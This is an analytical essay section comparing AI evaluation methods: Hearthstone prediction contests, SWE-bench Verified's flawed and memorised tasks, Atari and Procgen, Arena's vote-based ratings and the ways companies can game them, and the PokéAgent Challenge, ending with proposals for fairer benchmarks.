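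### Hearthstone as a prediction task

Researchers have used Hearthstone for a data-science competition as well as for a playing contest. *Helping AI to Play Hearthstone* (Janusz, Tajmajer and Świechowski, 2017) describes a challenge held in spring 2017, a year before the first Hearthstone AI Competition. Entrants had to estimate the first player's chance of winning from each of 750,000 positions, rather than write an agent. For training, they received another 3.25 million positions from games between players that moved at random, along with the winner of each game.

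The score was the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen winning position above a randomly chosen losing one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. During the contest, entrants saw only a preliminary score based on 5 per cent of the test positions, and the other 95 per cent decided the final ranking.

Separating the preliminary score from the final score keeps teams from choosing their final entry by a lucky result, a problem that also affects game ladders. The 188 teams submitted 4,067 sets of predictions, 384 of them from the runner-up. If the positions were independent, a preliminary score would have a standard error of about 0.002, close to the final gap of 0.0027 between first and second place. A team that kept the version with the best preliminary score would therefore have chosen it partly by luck. The final score used 19 times as many positions, and teams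 could not use it to choose their entries.

The organisers also tested entrants on unfamiliar decks. The training games used nine decks and the test games used 27, some of which contained cards that never appeared in training. The organisers kept the test answers private, but a few weeks into the contest they found that the data unintentionally revealed information about the results. They moved 1.25 million of the original test positions into the training set and used a different set of games for the final test.

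The winner scored 0.8019 with a combination of neural networks. The organisers' baseline, a simple neural network, scored 0.7846 and would have come 94th. The absolute scores show how little the leading teams gained over the baseline, which a ranking alone would not show.

How much the gain would improve play is less clear. A predictor can't choose moves by itself, although a search can use it to judge positions. Positions from random play may also differ from those that good players reach. Janusz and colleagues checked this with a simple network of their own, which scored about 0.79 on the contest's test data and about 0.75 on positions from games between tree-search agents, so most of the skill carried over. To find out whether the winner's extra 0.017 improved play, they could have put the winning predictor and the baseline into the same search agent and had the two versions play each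 other.

The challenge returned in 2018 with a different task. According to *Improving Hearthstone AI by Combining MCTS and Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), entrants had to predict the win rates of whole decks from earlier games between bots using similar decks.

### Fixed questions and SWE-bench Verified

A fixed question set is cheap to run and gives every model the same task, but its questions can end up in training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, is an example of this problem. Each task comes from a bug report in one of 12 public software projects. The model receives the report and the unrepaired code, then writes a change. Hidden tests check whether the change fixes the bug without breaking anything else.

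OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers had audited 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these, even though three experts had checked each task when OpenAI put the set together. Some tests required a particular way of writing the solution, and others checked for features that the task description did not mention.

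That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 per cent of the set. A model that solved every task except the faulty ones would score about 84 per cent. The best published score was 80.9 per cent, up from 74.9 six months earlier, so there was little room for real improvement.

Models could also pass faulty tests by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task's tests required a setting with a specific name that the task description left out. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the name from the software's release notes. OpenAI also tested three models from different companies for memorisation, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

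Games are less exposed to faulty tests and memorised answers. The referee decides who won by applying the rules, so nobody has to write a separate test for each game. A model can solve a programming task by remembering the answer, but after a memorised chess opening it still has to play the rest of the game. However, a harness can have the same effect as a faulty test, as the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 showed.

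### Atari and Procgen

In the Arcade Learning Environment, agents play games made for the Atari 2600 console. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) credits this benchmark with setting off a decade of progress in reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error. Each research group runs its own experiments, so results are comparable only if the groups use the same settings.

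The Atari benchmark does not pit agents against each other, so agents from different years are easy to compare. Researchers often rescale the points so that random play scores 0 per cent and a human tester scores 100. If random play earns 200 points and the tester earns 1,200, an agent with 2,200 points scores 200 per cent. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human reference in all 57 games of the standard set. After that, researchers no longer needed the suite to find out whether an agent could reach that reference, but they could still use it to compare how quickly agents learn.

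Researchers usually train and test agents on the same Atari games. The original games also have no randomness, so an agent can score well by repeating a memorised sequence of actions. To prevent this, later versions of the suite sometimes repeat the agent's previous action at random. Procgen, a set of 16 games that OpenAI released in 2019, goes further by generating new levels. An agent typically trains on 200 or 500 levels and is scored on others from the same generator. This is the single-player equivalent of holding out decks or maps, and it has the same limit, because the new levels still follow a familiar pattern.

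### Votes on chatbot answers

On Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model. Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It is now a company valued at $3.1 billion that sells evaluations to AI developers, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its customers can therefore include companies whose models it ranks. Google has a related conflict of interest with Game Arena, where its own models compete. Google chooses the games and writes the harness, though it can't decide who wins a game of chess.

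*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million Arena comparisons and found that companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. To see how much ratings could differ by chance alone, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

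Arena replied, correctly, that the two ratings agree within their margins of error, but selecting the best score can still inflate a rating. The margins were about 20 points either way, so the standard error was roughly 11. With an error of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would be rated about 22 points too high on average.

The two sides also disagree about how much private testing helps. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but in another they report about 50 points from testing twenty. Arena objects that such figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

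New votes remove the benefit of a lucky rating, but not the benefit of choosing a version that voters really prefer. Arena regards allowing that choice as a useful service to developers. It seems fair if every company can do the same and the public gets the version that was rated. With Llama 4, the public got a different version. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made clear that its entry was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena then added the publicly released version to the site.

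Access to data was uneven too. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 30 per cent. In an experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style requests. Arena points out that a language model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

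Other studies point to problems with the votes themselves. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003 per cent of the votes, or 30 in a million, can change the top of the ranking. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) shows that people can help a favoured model even by voting in comparisons between its rivals, because a model's rating depends on the strength of the models it has faced. Even honest votes tend to reward answers that seem helpful and only weakly penalise factual errors, according to *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026).

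A game result doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but keeping the best of several scores rewards luck in games too, as in AAArena. But retesting the chosen agent is much faster in a game, because an organiser can run thousands of new games overnight, while the organiser of a vote arena has to wait for people to vote.

### Whether head-to-head games can saturate

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the best systems. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that Game Arena prevents this because the opponents improve along with the models. Ratings have no maximum, and a model can't stay at 100 per cent if equally good rivals keep arriving.

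Relative ratings can still bunch together. On Arena, the leading model was rated 1527 in mid-November 2026 and the eighteenth 1490, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary. With a gap of 37 points, the leader would win about 55 per cent of votes against the eighteenth. Ratings in games also bunch together as play approaches perfection. In noughts and crosses, any two competent players draw every game. Top chess programs are already close to perfect play, as are the leading language models in Shadarevian and colleagues' solvable betting games. A head-to-head format therefore delays saturation only while the game leaves room for better play.

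Even when ratings are well spread, they don't show progress. If models A, B and C have ratings of 300, 200 and 0, and all three improve by 150 points, they will win the same share of games against one another as before, so the table won't change. An organiser needs a fixed opponent to see the improvement. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues provide one for chess by having the models play Stockfish at several strength settings with known approximate ratings. They warn that this method is less reliable for models outside the range of those settings.

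They also argue that complex games cannot be learned by rote. That is reasonable for a whole game of chess but not for the opening, where weak models make few of their illegal moves. In two-player poker, a model can learn from published tables which starting hands to play, though it still needs skill for the rest of the hand. Using a known game reduces the damage from memorisation but does not prevent it.

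### The PokéAgent Challenge

The PokéAgent Challenge, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, let specialised programs and language models compete directly. More than 100 teams took part. In its battling track, each player brought a team of Pokémon whose details were partly hidden from the opponent. Both players chose at the same time from about nine actions, and a battle lasted roughly 20 to 100 turns. Separate contests used the rules of the first and ninth generations of the Pokémon games.

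The organisers released data from more than 20 million battles, along with some trained agents that entrants could build on. They kept several of their strongest agents private and entered them on the ladder as held-out opponents. Practice ran from July to October, and teams could open as many accounts as they liked. For the two-week qualifying round, the organisers reset the ladder and allowed each team one account. Eight teams per ruleset then met in a knockout, where the first team to win 50 battles in each match advanced.

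Many entrants finished just above the best public agent, which suggests that they had made small improvements to it. The private agents helped distinguish this group from the teams that could compete with them, which were clearly ahead. Of the 16 knockout places, 13 went to teams that had extended the organisers' public agents.

All the top teams used reinforcement learning or search instead of a language model's reasoning. PA-Agent, a neural network trained on recorded battles, won the first-generation final 50–28. FoulPlay, a tree search that guesses the opponent's hidden details, won the ninth-generation final 50–14. Karten and colleagues report that weaker language models often "panicked" after a small mistake and lost battles they could still have won. Time limits also caused some of the gap, because language-model agents switched to simpler methods when they ran short of time, and some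 ran out of time and lost. The organisers have since opened a separate ranking with much longer time limits.

In the speedrunning track, agents had to reach and beat the first major opponent in *Pokémon Emerald* as fast as possible. The game kept running while they decided what to do. Only six of the 22 teams finished.

| Player | Time |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Winning entry, Heatz | 40 minutes |
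| Average human player | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Fastest entry that relied on a language model throughout | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Organisers' agent with Gemini 3 Flash, average | about 2 hours 24 minutes |

Heatz combined the two approaches. A language model divided the task into steps and wrote a script for each one. The team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks with reinforcement learning. The resulting agent was fast but took 1,608 actions, whereas a slower language-model entry took 649. The specialists' advantage therefore depended partly on measuring time instead of actions. The language models date from early 2026 or before, so the gap may have changed since.

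### A new ability or a narrow one

Karten and colleagues describe Pokémon battling as "nearly orthogonal" to standard language-model benchmarks, meaning almost unrelated to them. They compared battling results with 83 models' scores on 49 benchmarks. Two underlying factors explain more than 90 per cent of the variation in the benchmark scores, and five benchmarks are enough to predict scores on the other 44 to within about seven points. The same two factors explain only 27 per cent of the variation in battling results.

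The results suggest that battling measures something the other benchmarks largely miss, but they don't establish how much, and calling the two "nearly unrelated" is too strong. One benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.77 with battling, and the correlations averaged 0.45 in absolute value. Only 16 models had both kinds of score. With so few models, completely unrelated scores would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.2 by chance, and a measured correlation of 0.45 could reflect a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.77.

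They also don't show what that something is. Karten and colleagues think it is strategic reasoning with hidden information and an opponent. It could equally be detailed knowledge of Pokémon, or how well a model works within the harness and time limit. If it is a general ability, models that battle well should also do well at other strategic games.

Game Arena's results give reason not to assume this. The table ranks the eight models that played all three of its original games, leaving out all other models.

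| Model | Chess | Poker | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 5 |

Across the eight models, the rank correlation is 0.62 between chess and Werewolf, 0.21 between poker and Werewolf, and 0.02 between chess and poker. Eight models are too few to estimate how closely the games are related in general. But the reversal between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 is not due to chance, because each model, in its better game, beat the other by far more than the margin of error.

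Gemini 3 Pro's poker result may come largely from its habit of playing cautiously. When it had the first decision in a hand, it raised 53 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for GPT-5.2. When an opponent raised first, it folded 44 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.2 folded 8 per cent. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues consider such caution a mistake in two-player poker, where most hands are worth playing. A sentence of advice in the prompt might fix some of it, and an organiser could easily test that. But playing more hands isn't enough by itself, since GPT-5 mini raised 98 per cent of the time and finished last.

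Shadarevian and colleagues found much closer agreement between model rankings on their generated betting games and rankings on other kinds of game. One likely reason is that their models ranged from very weak to very strong, which makes any two rankings agree more, whereas Game Arena chose only leading models. Another likely reason is that nobody had played the generated games before, so models couldn't rely on habits or knowledge from a particular famous game.

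Pokémon battling may therefore measure a real ability that other benchmarks miss and still be a narrow test of strategy. Researchers could check how narrow it is by having the same 16 models play newly generated games with hidden information. If the best battlers also did best at these games, after adjusting for their scores on standard benchmarks, the case that battling measures a general ability would be much stronger.

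### What each side could borrow

Data-science competitions separate preliminary scores from final ones. Game contests could do the same by keeping a second pool of opponents for a single final test. The PokéAgent organisers did this in part by using private agents, but entrants could play against them on the ladder throughout the practice stage and learn from the results.

Organisers could also copy OpenAI's audit by reading a sample of the games that strong agents lost. If many losses came from misread moves or missed deadlines, the harness or the time limit would need fixing before anyone drew conclusions about strategy. Organisers could also report an absolute measure beside the ranking, as Atari researchers do. This could be an agent's results against a few fixed programs or, in games where perfect play is known, how much each mistake worsens its expected result on average.

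Organisers of question sets could in turn create new material for every edition, as game competitions do. This is harder for programming tasks, which take experts a long time to write, than for card hands or maps, which a program can generate instantly. But the organisers could at least keep the tasks private and run the models themselves, as game organisers do with agents.

Vote arenas could require a fresh result after selection. Arena has promised something similar. If a company tests more than ten versions of a model at once, Arena will mark the published rating as provisional until the model receives 2,000 new votes after release. Vote arenas could also keep more old models in their comparisons. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. Keeping a few downloadable models in permanent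 rotation would give chatbots from different years some opponents in common, as past winners do in game contests.
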